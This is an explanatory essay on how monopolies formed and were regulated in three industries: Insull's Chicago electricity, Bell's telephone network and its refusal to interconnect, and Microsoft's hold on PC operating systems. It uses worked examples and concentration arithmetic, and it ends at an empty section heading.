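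The converter worked as an adapter between incompatible interfaces, so any generator could now serve any district. This helped the largest supplier more than the small ones, because Insull could buy a neighbourhood company, keep its customers and wires, and close its generators. Incompatibility and distance had protected small stations from his cheaper electricity, and they lost both protections at the same time. Insull's company had 22 substations by about 1902 and 33 by 1908.

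Insull was buying companies even before he had the converters. Between 1892 and 1898, Chicago Edison bought 15 companies and plants for $2.7 million and in most cases scrapped the equipment. About half the price was for physical property, and the rest was for goodwill, which in practice included eliminating a competitor.

Patents also helped Insull consolidate Chicago's electricity companies. In 1892 he asked General Electric not to sell electrical machinery to anyone else in Cook County, which includes Chicago, and the company's president agreed. General Electric held nearly all the important patents that Westinghouse did not. In 1897 aldermen created the Commonwealth Electric Company and gave it a fifty-year franchise, hoping to sell it to Insull at a high price. But the new company could not get equipment, and Insull bought it for what Platt calls a nominal amount. He then used its franchise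 to buy the companies that served the residential districts. Insull had reason to combine these firms because generation would be cheaper, but the supply agreement also gave their owners a reason to sell, apart from any economies of scale.

### Bradley's objection

Robert Bradley, the president of a free-market energy institute, argues that competition had not failed and that utilities sought regulation for their own benefit. In June 1898, Insull told the National Electric Light Association, the industry's main trade body, that competing franchises frightened investors and so raised the cost of capital. He proposed that each company have exclusive control of its territory, and that public bodies set its prices at cost plus a reasonable profit. Most other executives preferred to deal with city councils. They changed their minds in 1907, when a committee led by Insull warned them that cities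 might otherwise take over their companies. The number of states with commissions regulating electricity then rose from three to 33 by 1915.

Bradley's main evidence is that customers were already doing well. US electricity production almost quadrupled between 1900 and 1910, whereas a monopolist would normally hold back output to keep the price up. The average price per kilowatt-hour fell from 3.36 cents in 1902 to 2.89 in 1907, 2.48 in 1912 and 1.97 in 1917.

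These prices can't settle the question, because many states had begun to regulate before the series ends. The price fell by 14% from 1902 to 1907, 14% from 1907 to 1912 and 21% from 1912 to 1917, so it fell at least as fast under regulation as before it. Better turbines would have reduced costs with or without regulation. The average price would also have fallen even if no customer's rate had changed, because cheap sales to railways and factories made up a growing share of the total.

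In Chicago, moreover, the company cutting prices was already close to a monopoly. Illinois did not set up its commission until 1914, more than a decade after Insull had bought most of his rivals, so an exclusive state franchise can't explain how he consolidated the city's market, though it could explain how he kept control of it. As Bradley notes, new competitors could appear while entry remained open, and that threat may have kept prices down even when none did.

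Insull replied that electricity supply is a natural monopoly, meaning that one company can serve a market more cheaply than several could. Two companies in one district would need two sets of cables, and each would need enough machinery to meet its own peak demand. Insull was not the first to argue this. Bradley quotes a writer who in 1889 thought it foolish to let several companies string wires over the same streets.

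The case for a single company is strong for the wires, since a second set costs nearly as much as the first and adds little. The case is weaker for generation, because a large city can use several large power stations, and different companies could own them if all could use the same wires. Insull wanted one company to own both the wires and the power stations, and the states that regulated the industry generally allowed it.

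### Technical scale and financial pyramids

In 1902 Insull began to buy utilities in the suburbs north of Chicago, and he later extended his lines into the countryside. MasterResource, a free-market energy blog, reports that farms used the most electricity in summer and suburbs the most in winter, and that the suburban company's load factor doubled in two years, partly because of rate cuts. The purchases produced savings because they joined customers who used electricity at different times to one system.

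By the 1920s, many purchases brought together utilities that could not share turbines or pool their demand. A *holding company* exists to own controlling shares in other companies, and many electricity holding companies owned utilities in distant states with no wires between them. These utilities could still share engineers and borrow more cheaply, but those benefits don't explain why some groups stacked one holding company on top of another.

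Suppose an operating utility has $100 million of capital, of which $50 million is bonds, $25 million is preferred shares without votes and $25 million is ordinary shares with votes. Just over half the ordinary shares, costing about $12.5 million, are enough to control it. If a holding company owns only those shares and raises its own money in the same proportions, about $1.56 million is enough to control the holding company. A third company on top reduces the amount needed to control the whole $100 million to about $195,000, though the added layers do not make the utility's turbines more efficient.

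It does make the structure fragile. If the utility earns $8 million and owes $4 million to its bondholders and preferred shareholders, the other $4 million goes to the ordinary shareholders. If earnings fall by half, the ordinary shareholders get nothing, so the holding companies have no income to pay their own debts. Insull's holding companies collapsed in the Depression, even though his power stations still worked.

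Published figures for this period often show 16 groups controlling over 75% of US generation, or three groups controlling nearly half. Both can be true because the three largest groups are among the 16, which leaves a little over a quarter for the other 13. Estimates also depend on whether a large minority shareholding counts as control.

If the three largest groups had 16% each and the other 13 about 2% each, the national Herfindahl-Hirschman index would be below 900, half the 1,800 threshold. But a household in Chicago could not buy from a utility in Georgia, so the index for that household was 10,000.

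### Separating generation from the wires

The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 put the holding companies under the Securities and Exchange Commission, which could make them remove the extra layers of ownership and sell utilities that did not form a connected system. The number of holding companies registered with the commission fell from 216 in 1938 to 18 in 1958.

The Act reduced national concentration but did not give customers a choice of supplier. A utility that left a distant holding company usually still owned the power stations and wires in its territory and remained the only supplier there. Utilities could also share load without a common owner. In 1927, before the Act, three utilities in Pennsylvania and New Jersey linked their systems in a pool while remaining separate companies.

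Generation opened to competition only after large power stations stopped getting cheaper to run. During the 1960s the average size of US thermal power stations more than doubled, but the fuel they used per kilowatt-hour fell only from about 10,800 to 10,500 Btu. In 1978 Congress required utilities to buy power from certain small producers and from factories that generated electricity along with heat. A 1992 law made it easier for independent companies to build power stations, and in 1996 federal regulators ordered utilities to let competing generators use their transmission lines on equal terms. Utilities generated 97% of US electricity in 1979, but by the mid-2020s independent producers generated about two-fifths of it.

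The wires remained monopolies, and regulators set or approved their prices. In much of the country, an independent organization now runs the transmission grid and a wholesale market but doesn't own the lines. In most of the Southeast and much of the West, utilities still own both generation and wires. Insull's rivals had each needed their own wires, whereas the reform kept a sole supplier of wires and limited its power to refuse competitors access.

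Even with open access to the wires, having many generators doesn't always mean that control is dispersed. If ten companies have 10 units of capacity each, the concentration index is only 1,000. But when customers want 95 units on a hot afternoon, any nine of the companies can supply only 90, so each of the ten is indispensable for that hour and can demand a very high price. Generators and traders exploited shortages in California in 2000 and 2001.

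Congress repealed the 1935 Act in 2005, which removed one obstacle to mergers between utilities in different regions, although state and federal regulators still review them. In Chicago, Commonwealth Edison, the company Insull built, still owns the local wires, but its parent, Exelon, split off its power stations in 2022 into a separate company called Constellation. In January 2026 Constellation bought Calpine, one of the country's largest owners of gas-fired power stations, after the Justice Department had required it to sell several plants. Chicago households can now choose which company sells them electricity, but Commonwealth Edison still delivers it.

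## Telephony: network effects and the refusal to interconnect

Insull's costs per customer fell as his company grew, but a telephone company's rose. Operators connected calls by hand at an *exchange*, where all the lines of a town or district met, and each new subscriber was someone everyone else might want to call. N subscribers make N(N − 1)/2 possible pairs, so growth from 100 subscribers to 1,000 raises the number of pairs from 4,950 to 499,500. *Universal Service* (Mueller, 1997), a history of early telephone competition in the United States, quotes a Bell manager who expected to raise rates by $5 for every 100 new subscribers.

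Bell came to dominate the industry anyway. Brookings' *Happy anniversary, Alexander Graham Bell. What have we learned in 150 years?* (2026) gives the usual explanation, that telephone service was a natural monopoly because it made little sense to duplicate wires and switches. Mueller points out that economists who watched the monopoly form attributed it instead to subscribers' need to be on the same system as the people they called. This is a *network effect*, in which a product becomes more valuable to each user as others join.

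### The independents

Until Alexander Graham Bell's two main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, the Bell company used them to shut down rivals of every size. In the mid-1880s, Bell agents confiscated the telephones of John Crump, an Indiana farmer who had set up a private line to a tenant's house, far from any Bell exchange. *Telephomania* (2014), an essay on early city exchanges, dates the opening of the market to the expiry of the second patent.

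Bell had left much of the country without service. In 1895 the 346 largest cities had 27% of the population and 83% of Bell's subscribers. New companies, known as independents, started in the small towns and farming districts of the Midwest, and more than a thousand of those founded between 1894 and 1898 were still operating in 1902. By then there were also nearly 6,000 cooperatives and farm lines, many of them a single wire connecting five to twenty houses.

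Mueller's figures imply that by the end of 1907 the independents had about 3.1 million of the country's 6.2 million telephones, or half. But 0.8 million of the independents' telephones could exchange calls with Bell's network, so only about 37% of all telephones were on systems separate from Bell's.

### Two telephones on one desk

Where Bell and an independent company both had an exchange in the same town, neither would usually connect calls to the other's subscribers, an arrangement called *dual service*. In 1904 it existed in 60% of American towns and cities with more than 5,000 people, or 483 places.

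Anyone who wanted to reach everybody had to pay for two telephones. In Louisville, Kentucky, 18% of the 16,263 subscribers had both in 1910, including 86% of banks, 78% of hotels, 25% of grocers and 9% of households. Shops printed both numbers in their advertisements. A household on either network could therefore reach most large businesses, but it might not be able to call neighbours on the other network.

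Mueller uses an example to show who stood to gain from a merger. Suppose each network charges $5 a month, and a combined network would have to charge $6 because a larger exchange costs more per subscriber. A bank that paid for both would save $4, while a household that needed only one would pay $1 more. Business associations in New York, New Orleans and Chicago did lead the opposition to dual service. The independents replied that even businesses had gained from competition. Before competition, a firm in Indianapolis paid $72 a year to reach 2,286 subscribers. It later paid $94 for two telephones that reached 21,000.

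### Why the larger network refuses

*Interconnection* lets customers of one network reach customers of another. Suppose a town has 100 telephone subscribers, 60 on one network and 40 on the other. A newcomer can reach 60 people by joining the larger network or 40 by joining the smaller. If the two connect, the newcomer can reach all 100 from either.

If a new customer would pay 10 cents a month for each person they can call, a network with 60 subscribers is worth $6 a month to them and one with 40 is worth $4. The smaller network must charge at least $2 less to win the customer. If the two interconnect, both are worth $10 and the larger can no longer charge more. If they don't, most new customers will choose the larger network unless the price difference is big enough, and each one who does adds to its lead.

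The larger network's existing customers would gain from interconnection too. Each of the 60 could call 40 more people, and each of the 40 could call 60 more, so each side would gain 2,400 possible connections. But the larger network would have trouble charging its customers for their gain, because the smaller one could then offer access to the same 100 people.

The table also allows for subscribers who belong to both networks and for a third network, such as a farmers' exchange outside town, that competes with neither.

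| Situation | People reached on the larger network | People reached on the smaller network |
|---|---|---|
| No interconnection | 60 | 40 |
| 20 of the 100 subscribe to both | 68 | 52 |
| The larger connects with 30 farmers | 90 | 40 |
| The smaller connects with 30 farmers | 60 | 70 |
| The town's two networks connect | 100 | 100 |

Bell's managers made the same calculation. In 1907 J. W. Gleed, of its Missouri and Kansas company, argued against a bill that would have required telephone companies to interconnect. He imagined a rival whose subscribers could each reach 1,000 people, while Bell's could each reach 6,000. The law, he said, would let the rival's subscribers reach 7,000, multiplying the value of its service by seven "without a penny of expense".

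Some independents at first wanted to connect with Bell, as this reasoning implies, but others opposed it. In 1896 a small company in Norwalk, Ohio, took legal steps to make Bell connect with it. At the next meeting of the state's independents, the other delegates begged its representative to drop the case, and he did. The independents had exchanges in 75 small towns in Ohio, while Bell had only 31 in places with fewer than 10,000 people. Bell was far larger nationally, but the independents had the bigger network across much of rural Ohio and, like Bell, did not want to share it.

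The courts mostly let both sides refuse to interconnect. In 1886 the Supreme Court held that a railway must serve the public without discrimination but need not give competing carriers the same terms. State courts applied this distinction to telephones. In 1913 California's supreme court overturned an order to connect two telephone systems, calling it confiscatory, but Wisconsin's supreme court upheld such an order in 1916.

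### What long-distance lines added

AT&T ran Bell's long-distance lines and later became the parent of the whole Bell group. It controlled the connections between the local Bell companies, so a local company that left the group would have lost its links to all the others. Mueller argues that better long-distance technology does not explain Bell's victory over the independents, because no more than 5% of calls went further than fifty miles. The lines that mattered to most customers ran to nearby towns, and the independents could build those too.

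Bell's long-distance lines gave some customers a reason to stay with it even where its local exchange was smaller than its competitor's. In La Crosse, Wisconsin, Bell had 1,400 subscribers in 1912 and the independent had 4,200. One of the independent's customers asked the state commission to connect its exchange to Bell's long-distance lines. Bell objected that it would lose most of its local subscribers. The commission ordered the connection anyway, with a surcharge to compensate Bell, and over the next four years Bell's subscribers left until it closed the exchange. Few cases from the period come as close to an experiment. In Janesville, where the commission ordered the companies to connect both local and long-distance calls, market shares stabilized, though the exchanges later merged.

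### How Bell won

Bell's most effective response was to connect with some independents and not others. In 1901 it began offering connections to independents that did not compete with its own exchanges, if they used Bell telephones and connected only with Bell's long-distance lines. Theodore Vail, who became president of AT&T in 1907, dropped the requirement to use Bell telephones. The share of non-competing independents' telephones connected to Bell rose from 25% at the start of 1907 to 79% by October 1909.

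The table shows why this hurt the independents that competed with Bell. When the 30 farmers join the larger network, the smaller one still reaches 40 people, but the gap between them grows from 20 people to 50. Each farmers' exchange had good reason to accept Bell's offer because its subscribers could then call the city. Gabel and Weiman, in *Historical Perspectives on Competition and Interconnection Between Local Exchange Companies*, likewise find that the agreements made after 1907 divided the market and weakened competition.

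Historians disagree more about prices. Weiman and Levin (1994), in *Preying for Monopoly?*, found that Southern Bell, one of the group's regional companies, set prices below cost when a rival appeared. Rivals that survived no longer earned the cash they needed to expand. Southern Bell also built lines between towns before demand justified them, which isolated independents in smaller places and forced them to consolidate on terms that suited Bell. In larger cities, it influenced local regulation to weaken its rivals.

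Mueller thinks price cuts mostly failed. AT&T's president wrote in 1902 that they had rarely if ever succeeded, and Bell lost more money than its rivals did because its costs were higher. But Mueller's own account of Ohio fits Weiman and Levin's explanation quite well. In 1909 Bell cut long-distance rates in selected Ohio cities. Its revenue there fell 12% while its traffic rose 53%. The main independent long-distance company suffered so badly that its president arranged to sell it, and it ended up with the bank J. P. Morgan, which was working with Vail.

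*Competition in a Network Industry* (1994) argues that regulation and imperfect capital markets kept challengers from entering every market at once, which gave AT&T a first-mover advantage. AT&T could therefore fight them in a few places at a time. However, it apparently did not use low prices to deter new rivals. Nix and Gabel (1993), in *AT&T's Strategic Response to Competition*, trace its preference for other strategies to habits its managers formed early in their careers.

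Many independents sold out once they could no longer match Bell's reach. They also needed money to expand, and city franchises often fixed their rates at levels that no longer covered their costs. In 1910 Vail invited about 25 of their leaders to a Chicago hotel and proposed ending competition, with Bell taking most large cities and the independents taking the smaller places. In 1912 Bell bought 136,000 telephone stations from independents and sold them about 43,000. The share of larger towns with dual service fell from 59% at the start of 1907 to 37% in October 1913.

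### Did the refusal to connect spread the telephone?

Mueller's most unusual claim is that the refusal to interconnect did a lot of good. Because neither side could offer calls to the other's subscribers, each had to recruit its own. Between 1894 and 1907, Bell opened about 3,500 exchanges in places with fewer than 10,000 people, three times as many exchanges as it had opened in the previous 17 years. In 1909 a representative of Bell in the Southwest admitted that the company had built exchanges and lines whose only justification was to make its service more valuable than its rival's. Weiman and Levin consider this kind of building predatory.

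In 1909 AT&T compared 39 cities and found 11.2 telephones per 100 people in those with competition and 8.2 in those without. The difference may partly reflect where rivals chose to enter, since cities with many potential customers were more attractive. The comparison also can't separate the effect of competition from the effect of refusing to connect. Connected rivals would still have cut prices, and lower prices alone would have brought in subscribers. What companies built when they could not connect is stronger evidence for Mueller. In 1894 an independent in Mt. Sterling, Kentucky, asked to use Bell's line to Lexington, thirty miles away. If Bell had agreed, the independent would have had no reason to build its own line.

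But the incentive to find new subscribers weakens once a network covers most of the places people want to call. By about 1908 dual service mainly kept existing subscribers on different networks from calling each other, and more of them were complaining.

### Vail's case for one system

Vail argued for monopoly in AT&T's annual reports under the slogan "One System, One Policy, Universal Service". By "universal" he meant that everyone with a telephone should be able to call everyone else, not that every home should have one. A telephone with nobody at the other end was useless, he wrote, and it became more valuable with each connection. People also could not know in advance whom they would need to call, which was a good answer to the claim that customers could simply choose the network their friends were on.

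Vail argued that two telephone networks could be perfect substitutes only if they had the same subscribers, in which case nobody would need both. He concluded that one company should run the system and public commissions should regulate its prices.

This is a strong argument for interconnection but a much weaker one for a single owner. Vail rejected compulsory connection between competitors because it would let a small company profit from Bell's investment, and because separate companies could not coordinate well enough. The courts took the first objection seriously as a property argument, and the second had some basis, since the independents used different routing codes and charged for calls in different ways. But 2.9 million telephones belonging to other companies could exchange calls with Bell's network by the start of 1914, so Bell could evidently work with companies it did not own, as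 long as they did not compete with it.

### The Kingsbury Commitment

The Justice Department sued Bell in 1912 for trying to monopolize telephone service in the Pacific Northwest, and some members of Congress wanted the government to take over the long-distance lines. On 19 December 1913 AT&T's vice president, Nathan Kingsbury, promised in a letter to the attorney general that AT&T would sell its shares in the telegraph company Western Union, stop buying competing telephone companies, and open its long-distance lines to independents.

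*100th Anniversary of the Kingsbury Commitment* (2013) credits the letter with setting a national goal of interconnection. A statement published by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) on the same anniversary calls it a milestone in AT&T's strategy to dominate the market. The terms better support the FCC statement's reading. The offer applied only to exchanges more than fifty miles apart, which excluded the great majority of calls. An independent had to build a line to the nearest Bell exchange, use Bell's lines from there, and pay an extra ten cents a call. Its subscribers could call Bell's subscribers but could not receive calls from them. Mueller found no evidence that any sizeable independent accepted the offer.

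The promise to stop buying rivals mattered more, because Bell then competed with an independent company in 1,234 communities. That promise did not last, according to Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*. In 1914 the government allowed one purchase in a town with competing networks, and from 1917 it let Bell buy an independent system if Bell sold the same number of telephone stations to independents elsewhere.

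A rule meant to stop Bell from growing at the independents' expense also gave both sides a way to stop competing. Suppose Bell and an independent each have 1,000 telephones in each of two towns. Bell buys the independent's exchange in the first town and sells the independent its own exchange in the second. Each company still has 2,000 telephones, so the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for the two towns together stays at 5,000. But the index for each town rises from 5,000 to 10,000, and customers in both towns can no longer choose between telephone companies.

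In 1921 the Willis-Graham Act allowed telephone companies to merge with the approval of state authorities and the federal Interstate Commerce Commission. Broadband Breakfast reports that regulators approved 271 of 274 requests. History of Computer Communications notes that many independents wanted to sell by this time because Bell had already eliminated their allies in many important places. The Kingsbury Commitment had delayed some sales, and the Act legally approved the consolidation that the companies and state commissions were already arranging.

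### Opening the network to other firms' equipment

Other firms could have sold telephones even where Bell was the only telephone company, but Bell's terms of service prohibited customers from attaching anything it had not supplied. Bell said outside equipment might harm the network, even though it had accepted other makers' telephones on exchanges that connected to its network since 1907.

The Hush-a-Phone was a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece so that other people in the room could not overhear. The FCC upheld Bell's ban on it, but a federal appeals court overruled the FCC in 1956. Thomas Carter's Carterfone held a telephone handset next to a two-way radio so that, for example, a worker in an oil field could talk to someone on the telephone network. In 1968 the FCC struck down the general ban on attached devices and let customers use those that did no harm.

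AT&T then required customers to rent a protective device if they connected equipment made by other companies. In the late 1970s the FCC replaced this requirement with published technical rules and a registration system, so customers could plug in any registered device. Companies that had never run a telephone line sold answering machines, fax machines and modems, and computer users could reach the early internet over ordinary telephone lines.

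### Long distance and the break-up

In 1969 the FCC let a small company called MCI offer businesses private lines between Chicago and St. Louis. Microwave radio, which sends calls between towers, had let companies build long-distance routes without stringing wire the whole way. But MCI still needed Bell's local exchanges to reach customers at both ends, and Bell also sold long-distance calls.

The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1974 for using its local monopolies against rivals. Under a settlement that took effect on 1 January 1984, AT&T kept its long-distance business and gave up its local companies, which were regrouped into seven regional companies. *The First Two ICT Eras* (2015) describes the break-up as a way to stop a leading firm from extending its position in one part of a network to other parts. A local company with no long-distance business had less reason to favour one long-distance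 carrier, and the settlement required it to give all carriers equal connections. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% in 1984 to less than half by the late 1990s.

The regional companies still had near-monopolies on local service. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required them to connect with competitors and to let customers keep their numbers when they changed companies. They also had to lease parts of their networks to rivals at regulated prices, a policy known as *unbundling*. A newcomer could rent the wire to a customer's house and install its own switch, or rent the switch too.

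Unbundling worked less well than the rules for equipment because a carrier that leased a wire needed ongoing cooperation from its competitor, which had to set up the line, repair it and charge a reasonable price. The maker of an answering machine needed nothing from the telephone company once the customer had plugged it in. The regional companies fought the unbundling rules in court for years. In 2004 an appeals court struck down the requirements that let rivals lease switching along with the wire, and the FCC then phased out such leases for ordinary telephone service. AT&T, which had relied on them to sell local service, stopped seeking new household customers that summer.

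### Rivalry in handsets, mergers among carriers

One of the seven regional companies, by then called SBC, bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name. The new AT&T eventually included four of the seven. Two others became part of Verizon, and the seventh now belongs to Lumen. The legal scholar Tim Wu sees a recurring cycle in which communications industries open up and then close again.

Mobile carriers also merged. T-Mobile took over Sprint in 2020 and most of UScellular's mobile business in 2025. Regulators had hoped that Dish would replace Sprint as a fourth national network. In 2025, however, Dish's parent company, EchoStar, agreed to sell much of its radio spectrum to AT&T and SpaceX and to serve its customers largely through AT&T's network.

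In 2026 AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon own the three nationwide mobile networks. Even if they served only 90% of customers, split equally, their part of the concentration index would be 3 × 30² = 2,700, well above the 1,800 threshold. Cable companies such as Comcast and Charter also sell mobile service, but mostly over Verizon's network. The network owners are also buying landline businesses, and Verizon completed its purchase of Frontier in January 2026.

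Interconnection now lets a customer of the smallest carrier call everyone, so the arithmetic of 60 and 40 no longer explains why carriers merge. Economies of scale are a better explanation. A national carrier needs spectrum and tens of thousands of transmitter sites whether it has 20 million customers or 100 million, so a merger lowers the cost per customer.

Handset makers still compete on all three networks. Apple and Samsung sell most smartphones in the US, so this layer is concentrated too. Carriers also used to have much more say over which phones their customers could use, and from 2007 to 2011 AT&T was the only US carrier to sell the iPhone. But Motorola and Google can now sell phones to customers of any of the three carriers without building a network of their own, and someone who buys a Motorola can call anyone who owns an iPhone.

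## Personal computers: one owned interface in an open machine

A Motorola phone can call an iPhone but can't run iPhone programs. Developers write programs for a particular *operating system*, the software that manages a device's memory, storage and screen. Programs use the system's ready-made functions through its *application programming interfaces*, or APIs. In the personal computer (PC) industry, hundreds of companies made hardware, but one company owned the APIs that most programs needed.

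### Why IBM bought its parts

Sales of small computers had reached $1 billion by 1980, according to Living Computers' *IBM Personal Computer*, but IBM had nothing to offer most buyers. *The IBM PC, Part 1* (2026) notes that its 5100, a single-user machine for scientists and engineers, started at $9,000. IBM normally designed and made nearly everything itself. TechSpot's *1980* describes this approach as good for profits but slow, partly because the company's divisions fought one another.

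In 1980, about a dozen IBM employees in Florida had 30 days to build a prototype of a cheaper computer, and they finished early. Hackaday's *The IBM PC That Broke IBM* (2017) summarizes their plan, which called for industry-standard parts that shop staff could repair, including a processor already on the market. The plan also called for an open design, partly because some IBM employees used the Apple II and liked its expansion slots.

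Intel supplied the processor and Microsoft supplied the operating system, which it had bought from a small Seattle company and adapted. Microsoft licensed the system to IBM but kept the right to sell it to others as MS-DOS. IBM also offered a competing system, CP/M-86, for $240, but most buyers chose IBM's version of DOS, which cost $40.

The PC went on sale in August 1981 and soon became the standard business machine. Buyers were already waiting for a standard, according to *The IBM PC, Part 2* (2026), and IBM's brand and marketing made its computer the most convincing candidate.

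### Copying the BIOS

A rival could buy the same chips, disk drives and operating system as IBM. The main exception was the BIOS (basic input/output system), a small program on a chip that starts the computer and passes requests from the operating system to the keyboard, screen and disks. IBM had printed the code in a technical manual to help outside developers, but it owned the copyright.

Copyright protects a program's code but not the functions it performs, so rivals used a *clean-room* method. One group of engineers studied IBM's BIOS and described how it responded to each request. A second group, who had never seen IBM's code, wrote a new program from the description. Columbia Data Products sold a PC with such a BIOS in 1982, and Compaq soon followed. IBM sued companies that had copied its code, but it had no such case against Columbia or Compaq. From 1984 Phoenix Technologies sold a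 compatible BIOS to other manufacturers, so newcomers didn't have to write their own.

The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *The IBM PC* (Communications of the ACM, 2012) that people tested these "clones" by running the spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3 and Microsoft Flight Simulator, because both relied on quirks of IBM's hardware. Some companies, including Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), tried to improve on IBM's design in ways that made their machines less compatible, and buyers rejected them.

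IBM tried to regain control in 1987 with a new range, the PS/2, whose expansion cards used a heavily patented connection called the Micro Channel. IBM expected clone makers to pay for licences. Few observers thought IBM's older design, the PC/AT, would last long without IBM. But the clone makers kept using the older design, and Intel and Microsoft continued to supply them. Compaq had already put Intel's newest processor into that design in 1986, before IBM did. By 1994 IBM no longer led the PC market.

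### Why the layers turned out differently

Andy Grove, then Intel's chief executive, illustrated the change in a picture that Baldwin reproduces. At first, IBM, DEC, Wang and others were each integrated from top to bottom. By 1995 the industry had split into layers, and a customer could combine a chip, a computer and an operating system from three different companies.

A manufacturer could assemble a clone in about an hour with a screwdriver. Haigh writes that the only custom part it needed was a small badge with its logo. The parts all fitted into the same machine, but rivals could copy some much more easily than others.

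| Part | What a rival had to match | What happened to the suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Disk drives | A connector, a set of commands and the size of the drive bay | Dozens of makers in the 1980s, three since 2012 |
| Complete PCs | The layout of the PC/AT and a compatible BIOS | The lead passed from IBM to Compaq, Dell, HP and Lenovo |
| Processors | Intel's instruction set | Several licensed makers at first, later Intel with AMD as its main rival |
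| Operating systems | Thousands of APIs, with more in each version | Microsoft had over 90% throughout the 1990s |

Some hardware layers ended up with few suppliers. Economies of scale reduced the number of hard disk makers to three, and three companies make most of the world's memory chips. In 2026 a memory shortage raised the price of phones, and Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026) attributes a 16% fall in third-quarter smartphone sales to the shortage. Still, a PC maker can replace Samsung's memory with Micron's, and the customer's programs will run as before.

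Intel's position was closer to Microsoft's. IBM had wanted a second source for the processor, so Intel licensed its early designs to AMD and others. Intel stopped licensing with the 386 in 1985, and clone makers could buy that chip only from Intel until AMD began selling its own version in 1991. By 1996 Intel was making so many of the other important chips in a PC that it could introduce a new standard layout for the main circuit board, which no company had been able to do since IBM abandoned the PC/AT.

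### The applications barrier to entry

In 1998 the US Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft for illegally protecting a monopoly in PC operating systems. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson of the US District Court for the District of Columbia issued his *Findings of Fact* in November 1999. He found that Microsoft's share of operating systems for Intel-compatible PCs had been above 90% in every year of the previous decade and at least 95% for the last couple of years. Its share would still have been well above 80% if Apple's computers were included.

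Jackson attributed this stability to what he called the *applications barrier to entry*, which works in four steps:

1. People choose an operating system for the applications it can run, including ones they might want later.
2. Writing an application is expensive but copying it costs almost nothing, so developers want as many customers as possible and write first for the system with the most users.
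3. Adapting an application to another system, known as *porting*, costs more money, and developers do it only if they expect the extra sales to cover the cost.
4. The system with the most users therefore gets the most applications, which attract more users.

Suppose Windows has 95 million users and a rival system has 5 million. One user in a hundred on each system would buy an application that earns its developer $20 a copy. The Windows version brings in $19 million, and a version for the rival would bring in $1 million. If porting costs $1.5 million, the developer would lose $500,000 by doing it. Porting would break even if the rival had 7.5 million users, but people have little reason to switch until the applications exist. Developers might all profit if they ported their programs together, but each would rather wait for the others to do it first.

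The rival could offer to cover the developers' losses. Jackson found that Windows supported more than 70,000 applications, and covering that many at $500,000 each would cost $35 billion. Developers do have one incentive to write for a new system, because the first to offer a word processor for it has no competition there. Jackson thought this might attract one product in each major category, after which the incentive would disappear and the system could stall.

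The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, disputed the figure of 70,000. Its critic searched Amazon's catalogue and, after removing duplicates and programs for other systems, found no more than 1,300 unique Windows desktop applications, not counting games and educational programs. At the cost per port in the example above, 1,300 ports would cost $650 million, which IBM could have afforded. But IBM's own operating system, OS/2, had about 2,500 applications at its peak and Apple's had more than 12,000, and neither seriously threatened Windows. Those counts may also contain duplicates, but they suggest that the total matters less than whether customers can get the programs they use and future versions of them.

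### Why OS/2 and copies of Windows failed

IBM introduced OS/2 Warp in late 1994 and spent tens of millions of dollars trying to attract developers. OS/2 reached 10% of the market for Intel-compatible PCs, but in 1996 IBM gave up recruiting developers and concentrated on banks and other large organizations. IBM's own PC business had always needed Windows, and in 1995 the company calculated that the business would lose between 70% and 90% of its sales if it did not install Windows 95.

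IBM also tried to build a *compatibility layer*, software that copied part of the Windows APIs so that Windows programs would run on OS/2. Clone makers had done the same with the BIOS, but the BIOS was small, and IBM could not change it much without breaking existing programs. Windows 98 had nearly 10,000 APIs, and Microsoft added more with each version. By the time a rival had copied the existing ones, developers would have started using new ones. Each new version of Windows still ran the old programs, so Microsoft's own customers could upgrade without losing them.

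Jackson thought copying Windows was virtually impossible. Volunteers had been working on a compatibility layer called Wine since 1993, and in 2018 the games company Valve released Proton, which builds on it. Proton now runs many Windows games on Linux, so Jackson was too pessimistic about the engineering. But the work took 25 years, much too long to help a company competing with Windows 95.

### Licences that made rivals more expensive

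Microsoft's contracts also discouraged PC makers from using other systems. Under a *per-processor licence*, a manufacturer paid Microsoft for every computer it shipped with a given type of processor, whether or not the computer came with MS-DOS. Suppose the fee was $30 and a competing system, DR-DOS, cost $20. A manufacturer would pay $50 for each computer with DR-DOS, compared with $30 for each one with MS-DOS. Even if DR-DOS had been free, the manufacturer would have saved nothing by choosing it.

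The Justice Department estimated that these licences covered 60% of MS-DOS sales to manufacturers in 1993, and Microsoft agreed to end them in a 1994 settlement. The licences had mattered because DR-DOS could run most MS-DOS programs, so the applications barrier did little to protect Microsoft from it. Ending them did not reduce Microsoft's market share. Windows 95 soon replaced MS-DOS on new computers, and DR-DOS could not run programs written for Windows 95.

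Microsoft could still set the terms for PC makers. It charged less to those that installed an operating system on almost every machine, which reduced piracy but made it harder for customers to buy a PC without Windows. Of the five largest manufacturers, Gateway and IBM had resisted some of Microsoft's demands, and according to the *Findings of Fact* they paid more for Windows than Compaq, Dell and Hewlett-Packard did. An internal Microsoft study considered charging $49 for an upgrade to Windows 98 but found that $89 would bring in the most revenue, and Microsoft charged $89.

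### Netscape and Java

Netscape and Sun Microsystems could win users without persuading them to give up Windows. Netscape's web browser, Navigator, ran on more than 15 operating systems and had some APIs of its own. A program that used only those APIs would run on all these systems without porting. Windows users could install Navigator alongside their existing programs, so it could become popular before many developers had written programs for it.

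Sun's Java was a programming language with its own library of functions. A program called a virtual machine translated Java code for the computer's operating system, so developers could in principle write an application once and run it on any operating system. Sun still had to get the virtual machine onto Windows PCs. In May 1995 Netscape agreed to include it with every copy of Navigator, so Sun did not have to depend on Microsoft to distribute it.

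That month Bill Gates, Microsoft's chief executive, warned colleagues that Netscape's strategy would "commoditize the underlying operating system". Profit could then move to another layer, as in Christensen's theory. The danger was not immediate, because Navigator and Java together had fewer than 1,000 APIs, a tenth as many as Windows 98.

Microsoft built its own browser, Internet Explorer, into Windows at no extra charge, stopped PC makers from removing it, and made deals with internet providers to promote it. It also gave Java developers tools that could lead them to unknowingly write programs that ran only on Windows. By the end of the decade, Internet Explorer was the most widely used browser. The Justice Department argued in *U.S. v. Microsoft* that Microsoft had blunted the threat browsers posed to the applications barrier and so preserved its monopoly.

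### Divided leadership, or better products

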